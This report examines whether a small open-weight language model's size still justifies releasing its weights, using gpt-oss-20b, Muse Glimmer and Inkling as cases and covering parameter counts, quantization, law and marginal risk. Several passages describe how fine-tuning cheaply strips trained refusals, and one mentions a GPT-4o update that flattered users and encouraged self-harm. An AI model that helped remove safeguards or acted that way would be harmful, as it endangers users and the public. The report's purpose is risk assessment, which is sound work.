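# Rising Capability in Small Language Models and Whether Size Still Indicates Release Risk

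## What is decided when a small model's weights are released

A small language model is a text-generating AI model that fits on a single consumer graphics card, which at present means up to about 40 billion parameters. Many small models are open-weight, meaning the developer posts the trained parameters online and anyone can download, run and change them. The same developers often keep their largest models closed and sell access over the internet. They release the small ones partly because they think a small model can do little harm. That assumption is harder to hold now that small models, which used to be poor at nearly everything, match on many tests the frontier models (the most capable ones of their date) of about a year earlier.

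OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a good example to follow through the whole question. The company released it on 5 August 2025 with the larger gpt-oss-120b, and the two were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) puts the smaller model at about 21 billion parameters, of which only 3.6 billion are active for any given piece of text, a design called a mixture of experts. The model needs 16 GB of memory, and OpenAI described its results on common tests as similar to those of o3-mini, one of the company's closed models.

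Although gpt-oss-20b is now old, it is still a more useful example than newer, higher-scoring models because researchers have tested it in most of the ways that a release decision calls for. OpenAI reported that it scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, Meta lists scores between 83.5% and 85.7% for three newer open models of around 30 billion parameters, including its own. Different people ran the tests, so the gap is approximate.

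### Five terms

Parameters are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the numerical components that determine how a model processes its inputs. Most are weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's units, which is where the term "open-weight" comes from. Anyone who has the parameters and some freely available software has a working model. The parameters of gpt-oss-20b take up 12.8 GiB, less than many video games.

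Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The gpt-oss models write an answer one token at a time, each drawn from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Developers also measure training data in tokens, and OpenAI trained these models on trillions of them.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Most of it usually goes into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model gains broad knowledge from a large amount of text. Fine-tuning comes later, uses far less data, and adapts the model to a task or a style of behaviour. OpenAI reports training compute in chip time, giving 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors for gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b. People who download the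 finished model don't have to pay for this training.

A benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks used to compare models. The choice of benchmark affects how much size seems to matter. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b scored 91.7% without tools, and gpt-oss-120b, which is nearly six times as large, scored 92.5%. On GPQA Diamond, the larger model led by more than eight points. Scores can also be too high if the training data included the questions.

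Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) groups them by when they act. During training, developers can leave dangerous material out of the data and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. In the finished product, they can add filters that catch harmful requests or answers. Once the product is in use, they can monitor what people do with it. Developers combine these safeguards because each one can fail. By the developers' own figures, attackers using one technique, prompt injection, still succeeded about half the time when given ten tries.

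### What changes on publication

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version because everyone reached the model through its servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file and asked people to switch. Removing a model from a hosting site makes it much harder to get, as the paper notes, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can keep sharing them.

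OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that after release it would have no way to add protections or revoke access. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. Copies of the weights also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

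The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and shut down accounts. It can't do any of this for a copy running on someone's own computer. Licence terms are a weak substitute. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recall the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence expressly prohibited this.

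Developers of open models also learn less from experience because they cannot see how the models are used. If a closed model goes a year without a serious incident while its developer monitors the traffic, that is some evidence that it is safe. The same record is weaker evidence for an open model, since misuse could go on without anyone tracing it to the model. Özcan and colleagues warn against concluding that open-weight models are safe because nobody has yet seen catastrophic misuse of them.

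A developer can release safety filters along with the weights, but users can leave them off. The remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, chiefly its tendency to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can remove this tendency by fine-tuning the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such fine-tuning, and some report that their defences survive training on thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack these defences, the best of them last several hundred training steps. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome.

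Few people need the skill to remove a released model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues describe how one professional team can remove them and post the result, which ordinary users then download and run like any other model. Thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally.

Leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data looks more robust, since an attacker cannot recover knowledge that the model never had. Tse and colleagues count it among the most durable defences available. However, a user can still give the model a textbook or connect it to a search engine, and Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one version of such filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

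Closed models are not safe either. Attackers use prompts to get past their refusals, and some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models, which customers can use to override the guardrails. With a closed model, however, the company can notice the misuse, patch the model and cut the customer off.

### Judging the modified model in advance

A developer therefore has control only before the upload, and has to assess more than the model as released. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should assess what a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. They add that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one, because many more people can modify it and nobody controls where it runs. Some developers test the effects of fine-tuning directly through worst-case fine-tuning, in which they train the model for a harmful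 use themselves and measure how good it gets.

Whether a small model is too capable to release depends partly on what people can already download. Marginal risk is the usual term for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies pose. If an equally capable open model has been out for months, another may add very little, and Tse and colleagues ask only for simplified checks on releases well below the frontier. By that reasoning, a small model should often pass quickly. But each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of models, each only slightly riskier than the one before, can add up to a large increase in risk that nobody considered in any single decision.

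Holding a model back also has drawbacks. Open weights let a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, let people adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, and let outside researchers study a model's internals, which most closed services don't allow. Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were done. Staged release gives a developer more time and information before publishing the weights, but publication is still as irreversible as in any other open release.

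### Whether "it is small" is reason enough

Suppose a developer has a closed flagship model and a small model built by much the same methods. Is the small model's size reason enough to release its weights? Three companies have faced some version of this question and handled it differently.

OpenAI did worst-case fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even the modified model fell short of OpenAI's threshold for High capability. That result informed its decision to release both models. The model card includes ordinary safety scores for gpt-oss-20b but no worst-case fine-tuning, so the smaller model's release relied on an inference from the larger model's results in those two domains. The inference is fair if danger rises with size when data and methods are the same.

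Meta's case is closer to the imagined one. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) explains that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, its larger proprietary system. Meta tested Muse Glimmer's knowledge of chemistry and biology. For cyber risk and loss of control, it marked the rating of moderate or lower as "inferred", because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same rating. This argument relies on Muse Glimmer being weaker, not smaller, and is only as reliable as the comparison with Muse Spark. The larger model may not stay closed either. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta promised at the same time to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

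The American company Thinking Machines tested its small model directly. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned both Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested both for dangerous capabilities. Neither gave more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did. Direct testing takes more resources than inferring a small model's risk, but it is the only one of the three approaches that would have caught a small model more dangerous than its size suggested.

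Size is still useful evidence. Özcan and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy for capability and risk, and note that among the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Giving all ten the same scrutiny would make little sense. But a developer who relies on a model being small is using size to skip the tests, and a company that wrongly holds a model back can still publish it later, whereas it can't undo a release. Small size justifies release only if it is good evidence about what the model could do after someone has stripped its safeguards and trained it further.

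This report first examines the reasons for presuming small models harmless, the model's true size, and how it compares with earlier frontier models. It then distinguishes the model's stored knowledge from its reasoning ability, and considers what distillation passed on to it and how far extra reasoning time and tools raise its scores. Next, it covers dangerous uses in biology, persuasion and software exploitation, along with small specialist models built for biology and chemistry. Finally, it estimates how many people can run the model and chooses a better trigger for close review than parameter count.

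## Why small models are presumed to be low-risk

GPT-2 is the best-known early case of a developer releasing its smallest model first. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and said in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that it would not publish the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It instead published a version with 124 million parameters, a figure it gave at the time as 117 million. OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November.

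Parameter count was a sensible way to order these releases, because the four versions shared a basic design and OpenAI had trained them on the same web pages. When researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions, the average score rose with size, from 6.07 to 6.72 to 6.91 out of 10. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two scores as a reason for publishing the full model, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model.

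People still defend the release of small models on much the same grounds, arguing that a larger model in the same family is more capable, that others have already published something comparable, and that nothing terrible has happened yet. But the models have changed a great deal. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for almost nine months, and gpt-oss-20b has about 14 times as many parameters.

### Parameter counts in law

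President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made size part of the legal definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The order directed the government to collect safety information from companies developing such models. To qualify, a model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", be trained on broad data, be useful in many contexts, and either perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health or be easy to modify so that it did. A model with 5 billion parameters therefore fell outside the definition, however dangerous it was. A model that met all the conditions still counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

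The order did not specify whether total or active parameters counted, so the status of gpt-oss-20b would have been unclear. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before OpenAI released the model. Even while the order was in force, the reporting requirement depended in practice on an interim threshold of training compute.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a much lower figure for a different purpose. Under Recital 98, a model should count as displaying "significant generality" if it has "at least a billion of parameters" and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, meaning that it learned by predicting parts of the data itself. This helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, and therefore whether its developer has duties such as documenting how it was built. The recital does not classify smaller models as safe, and recitals are not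 binding on their own. Parameter count is also one of the criteria in Annex XIII that the European Commission considers when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Of the two texts, only the American one exempted models from scrutiny of their dangers because they were small. The executive order would not have covered a 5-billion-parameter model, though such a model is well above the European figure.

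California Governor Gavin Newsom challenged this presumption when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took a very large amount of compute and more than $100 million to train. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He gave no example of such a smaller model. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system ran in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. This objection is hard to apply to open-weight models, because a developer cannot know at release where people will run them. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a compute threshold.

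### The reasons developers gave in 2026

Meta released Muse Glimmer, its 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August 2026. The announcement, which the news site IT-Online reproduced, described the model as "assessed for open-weight release across all relevant categories". The model card, which Unsloth copied as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, is more qualified. In it, Meta says the model falls outside the definition of "Frontier AI" in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta rated the risks anyway "as a matter of prudence", inferring two of the three ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, as already described.

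For chemistry and biology, Meta ran six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting on Muse Glimmer, two open models of similar size, and Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from China. Muse Glimmer scored about the same as the models of similar size and below Kimi K3 on all six tests, by 1.7 to 17.4 percentage points. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". It separately tested the obstacles that would hold back a real attacker, and those results also led to a rating of moderate or lower.

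Meta therefore based its case for release on comparisons of capability and used parameter count mainly to choose the comparison group. Two months later, it released a far larger model, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as having 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta said the model met its framework's thresholds for release and had received extra safety training because its weights would be open. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company is keeping a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

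One of the two similar-sized models in Meta's comparison was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which beat Muse Glimmer on four of the six tests. Google's reasons for releasing Gemma 4 therefore matter to Meta's case. Google states in the Gemma 4 model card (2026) that the models went through the same safety evaluations as its proprietary Gemini models and broke its content policies less often than earlier Gemma models did. Those policies cover material such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Good results on these evaluations show that the published model behaves well, but they are weak evidence about what a person could get from it after fine-tuning.

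Google had explained more of its reasoning a year earlier, in *Introducing Gemma 3* (2025). It wrote that it adjusts the intensity of testing to a model's capabilities, and that thorough tests of more capable models often inform its assessment of less capable ones. It made an exception for Gemma 3, a small model, even though a larger and more capable Google model already existed. Gemma 3 had become good enough at science and mathematics that Google tested specifically whether people could misuse it to create harmful substances, and it found a low level of risk.

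Thinking Machines gave the fullest public reasoning for its first generation of models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It compared them with open-weight models already available to download, but said that finding a model does not advance the dangerous frontier was "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether easier access or customisation would make harmful abilities more usable. Four outside organisations tested for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control.

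Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, describes a model with 594 billion parameters, which the company first offered only through its own platform. It planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. The company released a second model, with 26.4 billion parameters, on 20 November, and this time the weights were available on the first day. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents the small size as a convenience, since the model takes up about 20 GB and runs on a laptop. The safety research it describes concerns whether people can still follow the model's reasoning, because the design lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down.

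The model card for Inkling 2 Mini also reports internal safety tests, according to the software directory TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). The company may have based the release on these tests, or it may have relied partly on its tests of the larger model in the same family. Relying on the larger model's tests would be the same kind of inference that Google described and Meta made for cyber risk.

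### The larger sibling as an upper limit

There is a good reason to expect the larger model in a family to be the more capable one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are positive constants estimated from the experiments. If two models differ only in N, the larger one should have the lower loss. Lower loss usually comes with better performance across many tasks, including dangerous ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that larger models within the same family were more capable at dangerous tasks after safeguards were removed.

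In Thinking Machines' own results, the smaller model also scored lower. Inkling 2 Mini solved 48.2% of tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small. A developer who has thoroughly tested the larger model and found it safe could reasonably treat its risk as an upper limit on the smaller model's. Testing both in full would cost more and usually reveal little else.

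The argument is restricted to one family because, in the same formula, a larger D can offset a smaller N. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training on more than four times as many tokens. Differences in method also matter. Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 31B are almost the same size, yet in Meta's comparison they scored 51.2% and 36.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, another software test. Inkling 2 Small also beat Muse Spark Open on DeepSWE, 72.1% to 60.0%, despite having over 200 billion fewer parameters.

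Models that share a name can be built or trained differently. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, a design that Thinking Machines had not used in any earlier release. It came close to Inkling 2 Small's score on PMPP-Hard, which tests how well a model can speed up code for graphics processors. A small model with specialised training could in principle outperform a larger model from the same family in one narrow field while remaining weaker overall, and a comparison of average scores would not show this.

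An upper limit is also only reassuring if it is low enough. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that, before mitigations, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "high risk" threshold in chemistry and biology and in cybersecurity. A small model could therefore be weaker than Muse Spark 1.1 and still reach the threshold. Meta's inference for Muse Glimmer avoids this problem because it used the lower-rated Muse Spark 1.0 as the upper limit. But the argument is least helpful to developers who have kept their flagship model closed because it is dangerous and would like to release a smaller one, and they are the ones who most want to use it.

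The argument holds today only if the developer has tested a larger model from the same family, without safeguards and in the domain of concern, and found it clearly below the danger threshold. The smaller model must also have had no training that could give it an advantage in that domain.

### What a small model adds to what is already available

The marginal-risk argument favours small models most when a much stronger open-weight model is already available, because someone looking for help with a cyberattack then has little reason to choose a weaker one. The argument can justify releasing a small model even if that model has some dangerous ability.

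Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. An assessor first specifies a threat, then estimates how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then gathers evidence of how much the open model adds to the threat, estimates how easily people could defend against that addition, and states the assumptions involved. Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to earlier studies of misuse and found that the research was often too incomplete to show what open models added. That finding weakened confident claims of danger without supporting confident claims of safety.

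The hardest part of assessing a small model's risk is choosing what to compare it with. Muse Spark Open is stronger than Muse Glimmer, and anyone may download it. But Meta suggests running it at home on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 GB of memory each, while a compressed Muse Glimmer fits on a 24 GB graphics card. For someone who has only the graphics card, the larger model is not a direct substitute.

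A defender of the argument can reply that this person could use the larger model over the internet. Meta listed seven companies that offered access to Muse Spark Open on the day of release. This is true for many uses, but an online service can watch for misuse and close accounts. Renting a bare server gives the user more freedom, but it costs more and takes some technical work. How much risk the small model adds depends on how many would-be misusers these obstacles would have stopped.

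The comparison also has to use models with their refusals trained away, as in Thinking Machines' tests, because that is how attackers would use them. Before that training, a model might score lower only because its developer had taught it to refuse more often.

Finally, comparing a model with earlier releases cannot show that it is safe unless someone has measured the absolute level of danger. Each release joins the baseline for the next, so Meta can point to Gemma 4, and the next developer can point to Muse Glimmer, even if no one has established that the first model was safe to publish. Meta's separate tests of the obstacles facing attackers are valuable because they do not depend on another company's decision to release a model.

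The marginal-risk argument holds only if the stronger model is a realistic alternative for the same people, for the same harmful task, after the same modifications. The small model need not be harmless, but the argument does require good evidence about the alternative.

### Seven years without a known catastrophe

Developers have published small language models since 2019, and no known catastrophe has resulted. Critics sometimes give this record too little weight. Many people have had unsupervised access to these models, and some of them presumably wanted to do harm. Özcan and colleagues are right that investigators might not trace misuse to an open model, but an attack that killed thousands of people would be noticed even if its link to a model were missed. The record is also evidence against theories that access to a fluent, unrestricted model would quickly be enough to cause mass harm.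 Attackers still need materials and practical skill, and they still risk getting caught.

How much risk a record without catastrophes can rule out depends on how many releases it covers. Suppose there have been n comparable releases, each with the same independent probability p of leading to a catastrophe. The probability of seeing no catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, a conventional upper limit on the risk per release. With 300 comparable releases and no catastrophe, the limit is about 1%. With 30, it is about 10%. The real risk could be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out a risk below these limits, and a 1% chance of catastrophe would be far too high for a routine product launch.

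The result depends heavily on which releases count as comparable. GPT-2 could write a plausible news story but could not carry out a long programming task, so its safe history is weak evidence about the safety of a model that can. Harm can also come years after release, because the files remain in circulation and people keep finding better ways to use them. The argument would be strong if today's small models had similar abilities to earlier ones and had been public long enough that serious misuse would probably have appeared. By early December 2026, Muse Glimmer had been public for less than four months and Inkling 2 Mini for about two weeks.

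## Working out how large the model is

People measure the size of gpt-oss-20b by its 20.9 billion total parameters, its 3.6 billion active parameters or the 16 GB of memory it needs. The choice made little difference for GPT-2, because every version used all its parameters for every token and stored them in the same format. A version with more parameters therefore also did more computation and needed more memory. In newer designs, one of these figures can change a great deal while the others stay nearly the same.

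### Total and active parameters

A language model is a stack of layers, and gpt-oss-20b has 24. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a much larger part that processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, that larger part consists of many blocks called experts, and each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 of them. For every token, a small component called the router scores all 32 experts, and only the top four process the token. The layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to the higher-scoring experts. The next token may go to a different four experts.

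The active count follows from OpenAI's published breakdown. The experts hold 19.12 billion parameters, of which one-eighth, or 2.39 billion, are active for each token. Attention adds 0.64 billion, and the final step, which turns the result into a choice of next token, adds 0.58 billion, for a total of 3.61 billion. OpenAI leaves out the table that converts incoming tokens into numbers, because the model uses only one row of it per token. Not every developer counts this way, so small differences between published active counts mean little.

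A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For gpt-oss-20b, that is about 7 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would need about 42 billion, because it uses all its parameters for every token.

Inactive parameters add to a model's capability, so gpt-oss-20b is not equivalent to a 3.6-billion-parameter model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, compares a dense model with 4.1 billion parameters to a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion. Both had 3.8 billion active parameters and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The mixture of experts scored 48.8% on a trivia test, against 33.0% for the dense model, and 58.4% against 35.5% on school mathematics problems. The extra experts improved reasoning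 as well as recall, with almost no added computation per token.

### Memory and quantization

The memory that a model's parameters take up depends on how many there are and how precisely the computer stores each one:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes, so a 30-billion-parameter model takes 60 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for newly trained models, and 15 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit version is too large for nearly any consumer graphics card, but the 4-bit version fits easily on a 24 GB card.

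The formula uses the total parameter count, since any expert may be needed for the next token. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) lists a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters at 70 GB and a dense model with 27 billion at 54 GB, both at 16 bits. The mixture of experts needs more memory even though it uses only 3 billion parameters per token.

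The formula also explains the size of the gpt-oss-20b file. OpenAI stored the expert parameters at 4.25 bits each, which comes to 10.2 GB. If the other 1.8 billion parameters take 16 bits each, they add 3.6 GB. The total of 13.8 GB matches the reported 12.8 GiB, because a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB. Running the model takes somewhat more memory, because the computer must also store the KV cache, a record of the conversation so far. Based on the dimensions in OpenAI's model card, a cache stored at 16 bits per value would reach about 3 GiB at the model's maximum input of 131,072 tokens.

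Quantization reduces the number of bits per parameter by rounding each parameter's value. At 4 bits, each parameter can take only 16 different values, which the software then rescales for each small group of parameters. This doesn't change the total or active parameter count, but the rounding can make the model worse.

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measured how much accuracy models lose under several rounding methods. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 74.8% on six reasoning tests at 16 bits. At 4 bits it averaged between 74.1% and 77.3%, depending on the method, and at 3 bits between 64.4% and 74.7%. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family fell further, from 72.5% to as low as 45.7% at 3 bits. Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two, including the apparent gains, are probably noise.

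Quantized models also tended to write longer reasoning. At 4 bits, the larger model wrote 4% to 43% more, depending on the method, and generating the extra text uses up some of the time quantization saves.

Evidence on longer tasks is mixed. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran models on ten software security tasks and found that quantization did not change which tasks the models solved. But their paper also cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization lowered performance by only 1% to 3% on tool use but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. Developers can limit this loss by training the model with the rounding already in place, as OpenAI did in the later stages of training gpt-oss-20b. For a safety assessment, it is reasonable to assume that a good 4-bit copy can do nearly everything the original can.

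Copies compressed to 2 bits are less faithful to the original model. Unsloth, which converts models for home use, compared compressed copies of Inkling 2 Mini with a reference version and checked how often both ranked the same next token first. The top token matched 98.0% of the time for a 17.6 GB copy and 90.6% for an 8.5 GB copy. These are the company's own figures, and they measure similarity to the original, not correct answers. Still, a mismatch on nearly one token in ten creates many chances for errors in a long task.

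### Running the same layers more than once

Twelve of Inkling 2 Mini's 24 layers run three times, so each token passes through 48 layers. Models with this design are called looped transformers. Looping increases the computation per token but doesn't change the total parameter count or file size.

Reusing parameters also makes the active count ambiguous. Thinking Machines Lab reports 3.4 billion active parameters, or 5.4 billion if a parameter is counted again each time the model reuses it. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) uses the 5.4 billion figure and puts the number of distinct parameters at 3.1 billion.

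Researchers at ByteDance and several universities had already built looped models called Ouro, which run all their layers four times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, report that the version with 1.4 billion parameters scored 82.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 59.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Ouro scored 67.4% and the Qwen3 model 73.2%. The two models had different training data, so looping may not explain the whole difference. Looping saves memory, but with four passes Ouro does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model of 5 or 6 billion parameters.

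Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) says looping makes the model work "like it had more parameters". That description is fair for reasoning but not for factual knowledge. Thinking Machines found that extra passes did not improve scores on factual recall tests, and Zhu and colleagues found that looping did not increase how much a model stores per parameter.

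Thinking Machines also released a research model that can run with different numbers of passes. Its score on a test of step-by-step reasoning kept rising up to ten passes, twice the number used in training. Users of a model like this partly control the computation per token, so a developer who tests only the default setting could underestimate what the model can do.

### Lookup tables outside the main network

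Cheng and colleagues built their mixture of experts mainly as a comparison for another design, Engram. Much of a language model's work is recognising familiar strings of words, such as names and set phrases, and an ordinary model uses several layers for this. Engram instead looks them up in a very large table. It converts the last two or three tokens into an address and fetches the numbers stored there. The network then weights the result according to the context, so it can ignore an entry that doesn't fit.

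A larger table raises the total parameter count but not the computation per token, since the model still fetches the same number of entries. The table can also be stored in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card, because the addresses depend only on the text and the computer can start fetching entries before the network needs them. Fetching early is harder with a mixture of experts, because the router chooses the experts partway through the computation. When Cheng and colleagues moved a table of 100 billion parameters into ordinary memory, the model slowed down by less than 3%.

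It is less clear how much the extra parameters improve the model. Moving 5.7 billion parameters from experts into a lookup table, with the total held at 26.7 billion, raised the MMLU score from 57.4% to 60.4%. Enlarging the table until the total reached 39.5 billion added only another 0.2 points, and scores on some programming tests fell. The researchers suspect they did not train the larger table for long enough. For now, a parameter in a lookup table should probably not count the same as one in the main network.

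### Streaming the model from disk

A mixture of experts uses only a few experts at a time, so the rest can stay on disk until the router selects them. In March 2026, Willison (2026) collected early results from people trying this. One person had run Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on a laptop with 96 GB of memory. Another had run a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

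The program Colibrì does the same for GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active. Its developer explained the method in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News. The parts that every token uses take up about 9.9 GB and stay in memory. The experts take up about 370 GB and stay on disk. Up to 11 GB of experts can change from one token to the next, and reading them from disk is slow. On a computer with 32 GB of memory, the developer got about 0.1 tokens per second from a cold start.

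Published sizes for this model vary widely, even though its total and active parameter counts are the same in every case. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, uses 1.5 TB, which is the memory formula's result at 16 bits. According to the download page for the Colibrì version, *GLM-5.2*, the 8-bit original is 756 GB, the 4-bit copy is about 370 GB, and a machine with about 25 GB of memory can run it.

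Streaming reduces the memory a model needs but slows it down too much for many uses. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, which would take more than 17 days at 0.1 tokens per second. A short answer would take an hour or two, which might not deter someone who badly wanted it.

Edge0 (2026) claims to have removed most of this penalty. The company says its Edge0-145B, which has 145 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, runs on a laptop at more than 80 tokens per second with peak memory of 29 GB. It keeps the most frequently used experts in graphics memory, a library of about 40 GB of experts in system memory, and about 48 GB of vocabulary data on disk. The 29 GB figure is hard to reconcile with a 40 GB library unless it covers only part of the computer's memory. The vocabulary data may also work like a lookup table. If it takes 4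 to 8 bits per parameter, it would account for a third to two-thirds of the 145 billion parameters. Until someone outside the company measures the model, the claim is best read as a sign of where the technique is heading.

### Which number answers which question

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Reported memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 16 GB |
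| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion (5.4 billion with repeats) | about 20 GB |
| Edge0-145B | 145 billion | about 10 billion | 29 GB peak |
| GLM-5.2 on Colibrì | 744 billion | about 40 billion | about 25 GB |

Total parameters are the best guide to how much a model can have memorised. Thinking Machines says knowledge depends mostly on the total, and OpenAI attributes gpt-oss-20b's weaker GPQA performance to its smaller size. The total is only an upper limit, though, because a model can't memorise what was never in its training data.

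Speed and running cost depend on the computation per token, counting repeated passes, multiplied by the number of tokens the model writes. Inkling 2 Mini and the dense Qwen3.8 27B have nearly the same total parameter count and the same overall score from Artificial Analysis. Inkling 2 Mini wrote 38% more tokens per task but finished in 9 minutes on average, compared with 38 minutes for the Qwen model.

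Memory determines who can run the model at a usable speed. It is also the figure developers control least, because anyone can quantize the weights or write a better streaming program after release. The models in the table differ 35-fold in total parameters but less than twofold in reported memory.

Inkling 2 Mini could be described as having 3, 5 or 26 billion parameters. A policy based on size therefore has to specify which parameter count it uses, and President Biden's executive order did not.

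## Comparing the model with earlier frontier models

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability unless the reader also knows its release date. According to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and scored 31% on GPQA Diamond. Two years later, gpt-oss-20b scored 62% in the same data with roughly one-eightieth of the parameters.

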